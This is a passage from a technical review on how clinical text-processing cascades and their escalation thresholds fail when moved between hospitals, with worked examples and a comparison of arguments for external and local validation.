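The other keywords have similar weaknesses. "Improved" may refer to the patient's pain rather than the drug's effect, or it may have been copied from last week's note. "Intolerance" could come from a standard allergy heading or from "glucose intolerance", which is a condition, not a drug reaction.

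Several of these changes could happen together, and their effects on the escalation rate could partly cancel. Longer texts would raise the rate and the printed heading would lower it. The hospital might then see a normal rate while the policy escalated the wrong notes.

### When scores move

A fixed threshold works only if a given score still marks the same kind of note. Suppose every note at the receiving hospital scores a little lower than an equally risky note at the source hospital. The policy still ranks the notes correctly, riskiest first, but fewer reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this. But when a feature changes meaning, as "discontinued" does under the printed heading, the policy ranks safe notes above risky ones, and no single threshold can fix that.

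Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, reports a repairable failure outside clinical text. The system predicts deterioration in heart patients in intensive care from sensor readings and other bedside data. A threshold carried over from another group of patients performed poorly, even though the score still ranked patients well and its probabilities were sound. The best threshold depends on how common the event is and how the scores are distributed, both of which can differ between groups of patients.

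*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* examines a cascade more directly, though again not on notes. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) built a two-model cascade for classifying small photographs, fixed its threshold at 0.7 and then degraded the pictures. In one test, the degradation grew gradually from frame to frame, and accuracy on ten classes of picture fell from 0.922 to between 0.80 and 0.85. The escalation rate also fell, from 0.505 to between 0.34 and 0.39, although a good policy would have escalated more pictures as they became harder. The cascade's answers changed less often from one frame to the next, which made it look more stable even though it had become less accurate.

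Mitra and colleagues also separated failures of the policy from failures of the stronger model. With light noise on the ten-class pictures, the large model was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, so escalation could still improve accuracy substantially. But the policy's ability to pick out the small model's errors fell from 0.69 to 0.35 under noise, on a scale where 0 is random escalation and 1 is ideal. They estimated that better escalation could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. With a hundred classes and severe noise, both models fell below 10%, and even perfect escalation would have gained almost nothing. Photographs with added noise differ greatly from discharge summaries, and the models were much simpler than current language models. Still, like many hospital pipelines, the cascade accepted the small model's answer if its top probability was high enough.

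### When a probability stops meaning what it did

A policy that relies on a model's stated probability fails when that probability is poorly calibrated, which can happen on just one question. Mallick and Roy simulated a mouth cancer cascade with a cut-off of 0.94. The small model was well calibrated over all 25 fields together, but on bone invasion its mean probability was 0.845 and its accuracy was 0.503, with an expected calibration error of 0.370.

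The cause was that the model answered "not involved" instead of "not resected" every time the surgeon had removed no bone, which was the case in 532 of the 1,113 reports. On the remaining reports it was right about 96% of the time. Its accuracy on this field therefore depends almost entirely on the share of operations in which bone is removed. With the same mistake, the model would be right about 77% of the time at a hospital where 20% of specimens lacked bone, and about 29% of the time where 70% did. Accuracy could change this much without any change in the wording of the reports or the model's probabilities.

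Mallick and Roy conclude that a probability threshold cannot catch an error of this kind. That seems slightly too strong, given their totals. The cascade's accuracy of 0.982 leaves about 500 wrong answers across all fields, fewer than the 553 that the small model got wrong on bone alone. So the cascade must have corrected some of the bone errors, presumably because many of those answers had probabilities below 0.94. A lower threshold would have accepted more of them. The result is not evidence that the probability separated right answers from wrong ones for bone, since the stronger model may have received many of both.

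The simulation used the same 1,113 reports to compare cut-offs and to measure accuracy, so the 0.94 accuracy has not been confirmed on new reports, including those from another hospital. The result also depends on the stronger model. When the small model escalated to Qwen3.5 9B, which also fits on a desktop machine, accuracy never exceeded 0.927. A receiving hospital that cannot send text to an outside service would have to find a better local model or lose most of the benefit.

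A change in the software can have the same effect as a change in the notes. Nimble, the other small model in the study, was right about the tumour's T category (its size and local spread) in 49% of 200 sampled reports when the pipeline sent all 25 questions in one request, and in 85% of the same reports when it sent two questions per request. A receiving hospital that grouped the questions differently could get very different answers from the same text, and a threshold tuned on one grouping might not suit the other.

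### Rarer conditions, lost notes and full queues

A change in how common a condition is can alter the escalation rate even if the policy treats each kind of note as before. For example, a hypothetical policy might escalate 60% of notes from patients with metastases and 10% of the rest. At a cancer centre where 30% of patients have metastases, it would escalate 25% of notes. At a general hospital where 3% do, it would escalate 11.5%. If the policy were tuned at the general hospital, with enough reviewers for one note in eight, using it at the cancer centre would give reviewers twice as much work as planned.

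Prevalence also makes a bad result harder to interpret. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* tested models built on routine clinic records, not text, at sites left out of their development. Low scores were usually due to few patients at a site having the outcome, rather than to model failure. The score measures how well a model finds positives without raising false alarms. It drops when positives are rare, and F1 behaves similarly. A threshold that maximised F1 at the source hospital may therefore not maximise it at the receiving hospital, even if the models make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates.

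If an early filter drops a relevant note, no later step can recover it. Suppose each hospital has 100 notes that mention that a cancer has spread. A keyword filter like the one Qu and colleagues use keeps 95 of them at the source hospital but only 80 at the receiving hospital, where more doctors write "deposits". If the later steps find 95% of the relevant notes that reach them, the pipeline finds about 90 at the source hospital and 76 at the receiving hospital. Even with perfect later steps, it would find only 80 at the receiving hospital.

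A note lost at the filter is also hard to notice because it gets no answer or probability and never enters the review queue. The registry shows the patient as having no relevant note, just as it would for a patient whose cancer never spread. If developers tune the later thresholds only on notes that passed the filter, the lost notes don't affect those thresholds either.

Too many escalations are easier to spot than too few, because someone has to handle them or pay for them. *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density* (Mikkelsen, 2026) illustrates how unevenly a single cut-off can flag cases across hospitals. Mikkelsen counted how often nurses at 60 American hospitals recorded heart rates in a patient's first day of intensive care, then flagged the 10% of stays with the fewest records. Half of the flagged stays came from six hospitals. A separate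 cut-off for each hospital would have flagged only about half of the same stays. The study used vital signs, not notes, and its flag didn't trigger escalations. If it had, a reviewing team at one of those six hospitals would have had far more work than the overall rate of 10% suggests.

Estimates of review workload also depend on whether they are based on answers or reports. In Mallick and Roy's cascade, 38% of answers went to the stronger model, spread over most of the reports. With a threshold of 0.8 or higher, no more than 11% of reports had all their answers accepted by the policy. If reviewers have to open the full report each time, a budget based on the 38% is far too small.

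When the queue is full, a hospital can let answers wait, hire reviewers or accept some answers without review. Accepting them in effect changes the threshold, probably to one that nobody has tested. The hospital could instead escalate a fixed share of notes, say the least certain 20% each day. This keeps the queue at its planned length, but more errors get through on days or at hospitals with harder notes.

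### Learning the hospital instead of the patient

A model can do well on notes from several hospitals by learning to recognise the hospital. This is called confounding by provenance, where provenance means a note's source. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it, using notes from two sources labelled for drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1% of notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% of discharge notes from Boston intensive care units. The gap probably came from how researchers had picked the notes, not from the patients.

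*DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes how the shortcut works. Let z be the source of a note and c some wording that has nothing to do with drugs, such as a local acronym or a template heading. Then

P(drug abuse | c) = Σ P(drug abuse | z) × P(z | c), summed over the sources z.

Suppose a heading identifies a Washington note with 95% certainty. The probability of drug abuse given the heading alone is 0.95 × 0.411 + 0.05 × 0.198, or 40%. With a heading that identifies a Boston note with the same certainty, the probability is 21%. A model can nearly double its estimate from the heading alone. This shortcut improves accuracy as long as the rates of positive labels in the two sources stay the same. If Washington starts running the model on all its patients, and a smaller share of them have a drug problem, the same heading will still raise the model's estimates and produce false positives.

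Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by training models on data in which positives were four times as common at one source as at the other, then reversing the ratio in the test. They compared accuracy in the group where each model did worst, where a group is one combination of source and label. For drug abuse, this accuracy was 0.83 with standard training and 0.87 with training on a balanced sample, in which source and label were unrelated. For predicting death from hospital notes, it was 0.37 with standard training and 0.47 with the balanced sample. The effect on the drug abuse notes is modest, perhaps because they usually state drug use plainly.

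Accuracy on the familiar mix of sources also did not predict accuracy after the reversal, which makes it harder to choose between models. Models trained the same way except for their random starting point had similar accuracy before the reversal but quite different accuracy afterward.

Larger language models don't obviously solve the problem. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on text representations from Llama 2. Its performance under the shift fell only slightly more slowly than that of a classifier that recorded which words were present. Llama 2 is far behind current models, however. And unlike a model that answers a question from the text without any training on local labels, a selection policy with locally tuned weights has had a chance to learn this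 particular shortcut.

None of these studies tested a selection policy, but the same reasoning applies if the label being predicted is "the small model is wrong" instead of "drug abuse". Suppose developers pool notes from two hospitals, and the small model errs on 20% of notes at the first and 5% at the second. The policy can cut errors by escalating notes that look like they came from the first hospital. If the second hospital then adopts the first's template, the policy will escalate its easy notes too. A policy tuned at one hospital can learn a similar shortcut from differences between wards or note types. Tan and colleagues give the example of palliative care notes, which contain discussions of treatment goals far more often than notes from a random sample of emergency admissions.

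Habits of care can also act as cues. In Boulanger's bedside system, 29 columns that recorded only how staff documented and managed a patient predicted deterioration almost as well as the full model (0.767 against 0.816, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). One such cue was whether anyone had ordered a lactate test, which doctors tend to order when they are already worried. The cue would mean little at a hospital that orders the test for everyone. Removing all 29 columns lowered the full model's score by only 0.007, so the developers could do without them in that case.

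### A thousand notes at two hospitals

When a pipeline gets worse at a new hospital, some of the extra errors come from the small model and some from the policy that should have caught them. An invented example shows how to separate these two sources of error, and why the separation is less exact than it seems.

A hospital runs a cascade on 1,000 notes, with one question per note. A small model answers every question, then the policy escalates some of the notes to a strong model, whose answers replace the small model's. At both hospitals, the strong model is wrong on 2% of the notes it receives.

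| | Source hospital | Receiving hospital | Receiving hospital, if the policy still worked as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the small model | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Notes escalated | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Small-model errors among them | 70 (70%) | 64 (40%) | 112 (70%) |
| Small-model errors accepted | 30 | 96 | 48 |
| Errors by the strong model | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| System error | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.2% |

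The last row follows from

system error = m(1 − k) + sr,

where m is the small model's error rate, k is the share of its errors that the policy catches, s is the strong model's error rate and r is the escalation rate. At the source hospital this is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.034.

The error rate rises by 6.4 percentage points between the hospitals. The last column of the table suggests a way to divide the rise. If only the small model had got worse, the error rate would have gone from 3.4% to 5.2%. On this reckoning, 1.8 points are due to the model and the other 4.6 points, or 72% of the rise, are due to the policy, which escalated fewer notes and caught a smaller share of the errors.

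But the calculation can also start with the policy. Suppose the small model had still made 100 errors, but the policy had escalated 120 notes and caught 40% of the errors. The system would have made 60 + 2.4 errors, a rate of 6.2%. In this order, 2.8 points are due to the policy (44%) and 3.6 to the model.

| Order of the steps | Due to the model | Due to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes first | 1.8 points | 4.6 points |
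| Policy changes first | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |

The answers differ because each fault does more damage when the other is present. The small model makes 60 extra errors at the receiving hospital. A policy that catches 70% of them misses 18, and one that catches 40% misses 36. The 18 additional misses occur only because both the model and the policy got worse, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging the two orders attributes 2.7 points to the model and 3.7 to the policy, which is reasonable but only a convention. Anyone reporting such a split should therefore state which order they used or give both. If the strong model also got worse, there would be three causes and six possible orders.

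The policy's part in the failure has two possible explanations. The scores may rank the notes as well as before, with the threshold now in the wrong place, or the ranking itself may have deteriorated. To tell which, the hospital can lower the threshold on a labelled sample until the policy again escalates 200 notes in every 1,000, then count the errors among them. If the policy catches about 112 errors, the ranking is as good as it was, and recalibration or a new threshold would be enough. If it catches only 80, the ranking has deteriorated, and part of the problem is in the features.

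The sample has to include notes that the policy accepted, because the error rate among accepted answers rose from 3.75% at the source hospital to 10.9% at the receiving hospital. A hospital that checked only the escalated notes would miss this. The policy would seem to be picking its cases better, since the share of escalated notes with wrong answers rose from 35% (70 of 200) to 53% (64 of 120), while the bill for the strong model fell by 40%.

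## The case for testing at other hospitals before release

The receiving hospital in that example could trace its extra errors only because someone had labelled a sample of its notes. Without a labelled sample, a hospital can easily miss such a failure, which is the main reason for testing before release. Tuning and testing a policy at one hospital shows only that it works there. Before release, the developer should therefore check for failures by running the unchanged policy on notes from institutions that played no part in building it, which is called external validation.

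Held-out notes from the source hospital are a weaker test, because a rule that works only thanks to a local heading will pass.

Many developers test only on notes from the hospital or network where they built their system. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a pipeline that pulls data from discharge summaries. For some sections, it tries hand-written rules first and calls a language model only if the result fails a check written for that section. This saved €321, or 14.5% of the cost of using the language model throughout. But all the summaries came from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, and another hospital's headings could make both the rules and the checks fail. *Who labels best?*, a 2026 study of scan reports on blood clots in the lung, found that a similar rules-first policy beat rules or language models alone. Its reports came from one hospital network and followed one template, and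 it recommends testing at several centres. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a 2026 review of work on breast cancer pathology reports, found the same gap for clinical models, with only one study that had validated a model across institutions.

### From Pennsylvania to Michigan

An epilepsy study from 2023 comes fairly close to testing a selection policy at a second hospital, although its models are now old. A team at the University of Pennsylvania had built a pipeline that answered three questions from clinic notes: whether the patient was free of seizures, how often seizures occurred, and when the last one was. It answered the first by choosing between "seizure-free", "having seizures" and "impossible to tell", and the other two by copying out the relevant words. The models could process only 512 tokens, so a selection policy found the sections headed "History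 of Present Illness" or "Interval History" and cut them to 1,506 characters.

In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (2023), Xie, Terman and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Some notes had neither heading, so the team rewrote the selection rule. The new rule searched for five phrases, such as "hpi" and "the patient was last seen", and kept 1,506 characters starting from the sentence that contained the phrase. If it found none, it kept the start of the note. The team did not retrain the models.

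Agreement with a human reader on seizure freedom was 0.12 lower on the Michigan notes than in Pennsylvania. The two extraction tasks barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89 for seizure frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for the date of the last seizure. The selected passage contained all the information needed in 85% of the Michigan notes. In the other 15%, the rule had left some of it out before any model read the text.

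The study can't settle whether the lost text caused the drop. There is no Pennsylvania figure to compare with the 85%. In the original study, *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes* (Xie, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), annotators labeled passages that the rule had already selected. If the rule cut off the sentence about the latest seizure, the annotators never saw it, and the label could become "no answer". The Pennsylvania score therefore left out selection errors. In Michigan, one author compared the pipeline's output with the information in each note, apparently the whole note, so lost text could count as an error. This change in scoring may account for part of the 0.12 drop. The sample was also small, so if accuracy in Pennsylvania was about 0.84, as the earlier study suggests, the true drop could be from about 2 to 22 percentage points.

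Xie and colleagues do not isolate a cause either. To protect patients' privacy, they kept the Michigan notes in Michigan and did not run their text comparisons on them. They think the content of the notes matters more than the institution, because accuracy fell further within Pennsylvania than between the two institutions. Within Pennsylvania, it fell by 0.17 from epilepsy specialists to other neurologists, and by another 0.12 to clinicians outside neurology. In the Pennsylvania notes, errors on seizure freedom were more strongly associated with unfamiliar text around the key sentence than with unfamiliar wording in it. The selection rule determines how much of that surrounding text the model sees, so selection may well have contributed.

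The Michigan test is good evidence for testing at other hospitals because the team had to change the rule to suit the notes there, though that change means the test was not quite external validation. The original rule had no section to select in notes without its two headings, and testing it on more Pennsylvania notes with those headings would not have exposed the problem. Models have since improved a great deal. *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models* (2026) reports expert-level results from DeepSeek-R1, a general model, on classifying types of epilepsy, but even a better model can't use a sentence that the pipeline has cut.

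### Moving text rules between hospitals

The eMERGE network's experience is also mainly of historical interest, because its programs relied on hand-written rules and older language tools. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* covers six of these programs, each designed to find patients with a condition such as lupus or eczema. For each program, one site built it, at least one other site checked it, and more sites then installed it. Building and checking took six months or longer, while installation took weeks.

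Much of the trouble was in selecting the notes. A program might specify "radiology notes" at a hospital that had no such category, so staff had to sort through the local document types by hand. Some hospitals had too many notes to process and added filters, such as keeping only patients with a related diagnosis code. At one site, many dermatology records were on paper, and the eczema program missed many patients. Another program, for patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease, did worse at its second site, possibly because it relied on counts of certain features.

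The sites adjusted each program together until its accuracy satisfied them, so these results are not strict external validation. The network proposes labelling 100 to 200 patients at both sites from the start, so that developers can revise a program against both sets without reviewing more charts. That would probably produce better programs, but the second hospital would then be part of the tuning, and the developer would need a third for the test.

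Han, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, took rules written at the Mayo Clinic for reading hip-replacement notes and first ran them unchanged in Michigan. The rules identified the surgeon's approach to the joint in 96.6% of cases and the method of fixing the implant in 95.7%, compared with 99.2% and 90.7% at Mayo. The team then refined the rules on 80% of the Michigan patients and tested them on the rest, where accuracy rose to 99% and 98%. The study tested extraction rules rather than a selection policy, and the task transfers more easily than most because surgeons describe these operations in much the same words.

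High accuracy can be uninformative when nearly all the test notes have the same answer. At the University of Iowa, the refined rules were right about fixation in 49 of 50 test notes. All 49 were cementless implants, and the rules got the only other case wrong, so a program that always answered "uncemented" would have scored the same. The rules also depend on a filter that removes other operations. When Han and colleagues ran the rules on keyhole hip procedures, to which the question about surgical approach doesn't apply, the rules still returned an approach in 11% of cases.

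### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent multi-hospital tests have mostly examined clinical models. Two of them are relevant to choosing a model, which is also a selection decision, even if the developer makes it only once.

In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tuned four medical models on American notes and tested them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. F1 for finding medical terms fell by 15 to 26 percentage points. GPT-3.5, an old general model that they did not tune, scored lowest on the American notes and highest on the Pakistani ones. A developer who chose a model by the American results would have rejected GPT-3.5. However, the team may have scored GPT-3.5 differently, which could make the comparison unfair to the tuned models, because its recall equals its accuracy in every test of this task and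 the other models' does not.

By contrast, in *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025), the model that was best at assigning diagnosis codes at the source hospital was also best at a second hospital, without retraining. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), on removing patients' identities from notes, also found little loss in performance. A small model tuned on discharge summaries kept precision and recall near 0.99 on referral notes from a different collection.

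A model's score can depend on which hospital supplies the training records and which the test records. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on another's, then swapped the two. The score was 0.927 one way and 0.968 the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures only how well the model ranks notes, so it gives no direct evidence that a cut-off chosen at one hospital would work at the other.

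None of these tests ran a cascade, or a router that picks a model for each note, at a hospital that had no part in tuning it. The case for requiring such tests is therefore indirect, based on related failures and on how the policies work.

### Leaving one hospital out

Suppose a developer has labelled notes from five hospitals, A to E, and wants to test a cascade with a keyword filter. Leave-one-hospital-out testing goes as follows:

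1. Set A's notes aside before doing anything else, including drawing up the search terms.
2. Build the policy on notes from B to E, with separate notes for training and for tuning. Choose every threshold by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest error rate at the worst of the four hospitals with at most 20% of notes escalated.
3. Freeze the search terms, prompts, model versions, number of questions per request and thresholds.
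4. Run the frozen pipeline on A's notes once. Check the results on a random sample that includes notes the filter dropped and answers the policy accepted.
5. Return A's notes to the pool, set B's aside and start again from scratch. Continue until every hospital has had its turn.
6. Report the error rate and escalation rate at each hospital, with the average and the worst.

The developer should also run each model alone on the same notes, to help tell whether a loss in performance comes from the models or from the policy.

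The five rounds test five slightly different policies. The developer will probably release a sixth, tuned on all five hospitals, so the results measure the tuning method more than the thresholds that hospitals will receive. Testing the sixth policy once at another hospital that was not used for tuning would solve this.

An average score across hospitals can hide one where the system barely works. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a 2026 study of models that diagnose respiratory infections but do not read notes, left out each of seven hospitals in the Chinese province of Sichuan in turn. The average F1 was 0.107, 30.9% below the internal result, and scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.049 to 0.140. A stricter test doesn't always lower the score. In *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature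 Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives*, also from 2026, a brain-scan classifier was 74.8% accurate when patients from the same site could be in both the training and test sets. Leaving out whole sites gave 76.5% accuracy at the five sites that had both patients and healthy controls.

The worst hospital's result is partly due to chance. If a policy had a true error rate of 5% at all five hospitals and the developer labelled 100 notes at each, the highest measured rate would average nearly 8%. The report should therefore give the sample size and margin of error for each hospital.

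Tests at other hospitals need to report ranking and threshold results separately. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* (2026) tested a mouth cancer classifier based on molecular markers on whole datasets left out of training. On the largest one, the ranking score was a respectable 0.81, but the classifier caught only 15% of the cancers at the chosen threshold. This is an extreme case, because leaving out that dataset also removed most of the training data. A change in prevalence can also make results harder to interpret. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) addresses this by testing on another institution's notes twice, once with the true share of positive notes and once with a balanced sample like the original test set.

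### How the test hospital leaks into the policy

Building anything learned from the test hospital into the policy makes the result look better than it should. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds or prompts on 200 notes from hospital A and reports the best. If each had a true error rate of 5% and their errors were independent, the best would show an error rate of about 2.4% by luck alone. In practice, the settings would make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) tests ways of choosing passages for a model to read. It compared several configurations on the same 200 patients and acknowledges the problem by describing the results as performance during development.

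Information from the test hospital can also leak into a model before tuning begins. Sumsion and colleagues chose some of their keywords by finding which words separated likely heart failure patients from others in the notes of both hospitals. If they used the same list for the swap, the test hospital's vocabulary had already influenced the model. The effect was probably small because the most important terms were obvious ones, such as "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", but it could be larger with rarer wording.

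Repairing a failure causes the same problem. If the filter drops hospital A's notes containing "deposits", the developer should add that word to the filter. But the developer has then used hospital A for tuning, so only a test at a new hospital can show whether the repaired filter is good enough.

### When only one hospital's notes are available

A developer with only one hospital's notes can still run a more demanding test than a random split by dividing the notes so that the training and test sets are likely to differ. In the 2022 Pennsylvania study, eight specialists had written 125 passages each. Xie and colleagues divided the passages at random, so both sets contained writing by the same clinicians.

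One option is to tune on notes from before a certain date and test on later ones. At the Portland hospital, where outpatient notes grew longer over the years, this could expose a policy that depends on note length. If the hospital has changed its record system, the date of the change is the obvious place to split the notes. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) reports a similar test across two Amsterdam hospital sites that had used separate record systems for most of the study period. The model was trained at one site and tested at the other, but the paper does not call this formal external validation because both sites belong to one healthcare system.

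Developers can also test on notes from clinicians or specialties they left out of tuning. In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) trained models to judge whether a sentence from a Boston intensive care note confirmed a diagnosis. The ranking score was 0.92 on the specialties used for training and 0.83 on others. Training on more specialties improved the average score on every test set, even though the total number of sentences stayed about the same. This is a reason to tune on varied notes as well as test on them.

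A model's accuracy can drop more between groups of notes within one hospital than between hospitals. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) returned to the Pennsylvania notes in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* and found that the tuned model was right about seizure freedom in 84% of epilepsy specialists' notes, 67% of other neurologists' and 52% of those from outside neurology. But testing on one hospital's notes, however they are split, can't show how a model handles templates that the hospital has never used.

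### Stress tests with rewritten notes

A developer can also create unfamiliar notes by changing familiar ones. They might replace "metastatic" with "deposits", move the assessment to the top, print "Discontinued medications" in every summary, or double the length with copied-forward text. If the facts stay the same, the right answer does too, so nobody has to relabel the note.

A test should compare how many wrong answers the policy accepts before and after the wording changes. Counting changed decisions would be misleading, because a good policy should escalate more notes if the new wording makes the small model less accurate.

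*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to automate part of the work. The pipeline can add typing errors, abbreviations and staff sign-offs to invented notes, and it uses a language model to check that each note is faithful to the patient's history. Such checks matter because a rewrite that alters the diagnosis would look like a failure of the policy. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), reworded medical questions had to pass an automatic test for unchanged meaning, and a clinician then agreed that 98–99% of those that passed had kept their meaning. However, a strict check may discard the most unusual wording, which is the most likely to make a keyword filter fail.

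The developer has to run these tests on the whole pipeline. Liu and colleagues found that rewording inserted notes had no detectable effect on a large model's summaries, but that model received every note, so the study did not test how rewording affects note selection. Stress testing takes little effort, and a failure is fairly convincing evidence of a weakness, but a pass is less informative because the developer tries only the changes that come to mind.

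### The next hospital

The main objection to external validation is that the next hospital to use the policy will not have been in the test. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (2026) compared commercial models on two groups of emergency patients within one health system. The models differed in how readily they flagged a missed diagnosis, and the study recommends setting thresholds for each group. If one health system may need two thresholds, a test at five hospitals is unlikely to establish the right one for a sixth. Notes also change after the test, for example when a hospital adopts a new template or an AI scribe.

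Testing a policy at more outside hospitals makes it less likely that the next hospital will have a worse result than any seen in testing. If the next hospital is no different in kind from the n already tested, all n + 1 are equally likely to have the worst result, so the chance that the next one does is 1/(n + 1). That chance is one in two after one outside hospital, one in six after five, and one in 20 after 19. It may be higher for a small community hospital, because the hospitals that take part in such tests tend to be academic centres with research staff.

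Testing at other hospitals can justify holding a policy back even if it can't guarantee success. If the policy misses most of the small model's errors at one hospital in five, the developer knows before release that nobody should install it without a local check, and can see from the results where to look first. Without that test, each receiving hospital has to discover the same missing search term on its own patients, and one with nobody to label notes may never discover it. This is a strong argument for requiring external validation before release, but a much weaker one for using the released threshold everywhere. A hospital would still have reason to validate the policy locally and to repeat that validation.

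Changes made after the test are a harder problem. The developer can date the results, record which version of the pipeline was tested, and repeat the test on newer notes from the same hospitals. Repeating it should cost less once the agreements and labelling instructions are in place. But if a hospital changes its note template between tests, it will be using a policy that hasn't been tested on the new notes.

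## The case for tuning the policy at each hospital

A hospital that has changed its note template can run a selection policy on a sample of the new notes to see how well it works on them. Testing a system on the notes of the hospital that will use it is called local validation. Its advocates usually also want the hospital to adjust the system based on the results, and to repeat both steps for as long as the system is in use.

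### The argument and the replies

The best-known statement of this view is a letter to *Nature Medicine* by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They object that developers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model, and that passing on one or two such datasets is then taken as proof that the model works anywhere. They also argue that models that use facts about how a hospital runs, as many do, shouldn't work equally well everywhere. If a model that predicts readmission did as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto, that would need an explanation.

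Their alternative starts with a test on the hospital's past records. The model then runs in "silent mode", processing data from current patients while nobody acts on its output. The hospital compares the output with what happened, fine-tunes the model on those cases and repeats the validation over time. A local test can also measure how clinicians use the output, which differs between teams.

The letter is about clinical prediction models. If anything, its argument seems stronger for selection policies, because note length, headings and abbreviations depend on a hospital's habits and have little to do with biology.

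Others accept part of the case for local tuning. La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues, in *Don't be misled*, hold that external validation is often neither sufficient nor required before a hospital uses a model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so no model is ever permanently validated. Last year's local test may therefore be out of date, which is a reason to repeat it. By contrast, *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was built.

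Some of this disagreement arises because a developer deciding whether to sell a policy needs to answer a different question from a hospital deciding whether to use it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes roughly this position. It would let a hospital rely on local and silent testing for a tool that stays in-house, and it gives external validation more weight when the tool is meant for use elsewhere.

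Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the original letter, also co-wrote a reply to it, *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The reply points out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Validating a sepsis model separately at each one would cost too much and take too long.

They also think that adjusting a model without knowing why it went wrong can do harm. Suppose a model that predicts cancer recurrence was built at Hospital A and gives poor probabilities at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it to its own data. If Hospital B's pathologists are about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original model would have served Hospital B better. Similarly, a hospital could tune a threshold to its heavily abbreviated notes a month before it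 adopts a template that replaces the abbreviations with full terms.

Knowing why a policy fails at one hospital can also help others. If a policy accepts too many answers because a template prints "Discontinued medications" in every summary, the developer can make the policy ignore headings at every hospital. If the first hospital only moves its own threshold, the fault remains in the policy that other hospitals use.

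*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) recommends at least one external validation before release, then validation and fine-tuning at each hospital. The hospital would repeat both local steps on a schedule, after events such as a change in procedures, and when monitoring detects a shift. The proposal applies only if the hospital can obtain the correct answers with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. For a model that predicts sepsis, the hospital can get the answers later from the patient's record. For a pipeline that reads notes, a person usually has to read them too, which is the biggest practical obstacle to tuning one locally.

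### What local tuning has changed so far

Direct evidence on locally tuned selection policies is scarce, so the case relies on evidence from related systems. One earlier example is ClinicLLM, a small language model that used admission notes to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on notes from all four hospitals in a New York health system and a separate model on each hospital's notes alone. They tested both kinds of model on later patients. In the table, a ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

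| Hospital | Local training notes | Ranking score, all hospitals → local | Calibration error, all hospitals → local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 → 0.740 | 0.21 → 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 → 0.732 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 → 0.716 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 → 0.572 | 0.42 → 0.22 |

Local tuning barely changed the ranking of notes at the two large hospitals. It improved the ranking most at Hospital 4, but only from chance to slightly better than chance. Calibration improved much more, at three of the four hospitals (the paper reports all four, but its figures for Hospital 2 are unchanged). Better calibration matters for selection policies because a threshold depends on what a score means as well as on how the notes are ranked.

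Rahman and colleagues also tried adding similar notes from the other hospitals to the training data of the two small ones. This raised the ranking score at Hospital 3 from 0.712 to 0.751 on patients from the same period as the training data. On later patients, it lowered the score to 0.679, below that of the model trained on all hospitals. A hospital that had tested only on patients from the same period would have wrongly concluded that adding the notes helped with later patients too.

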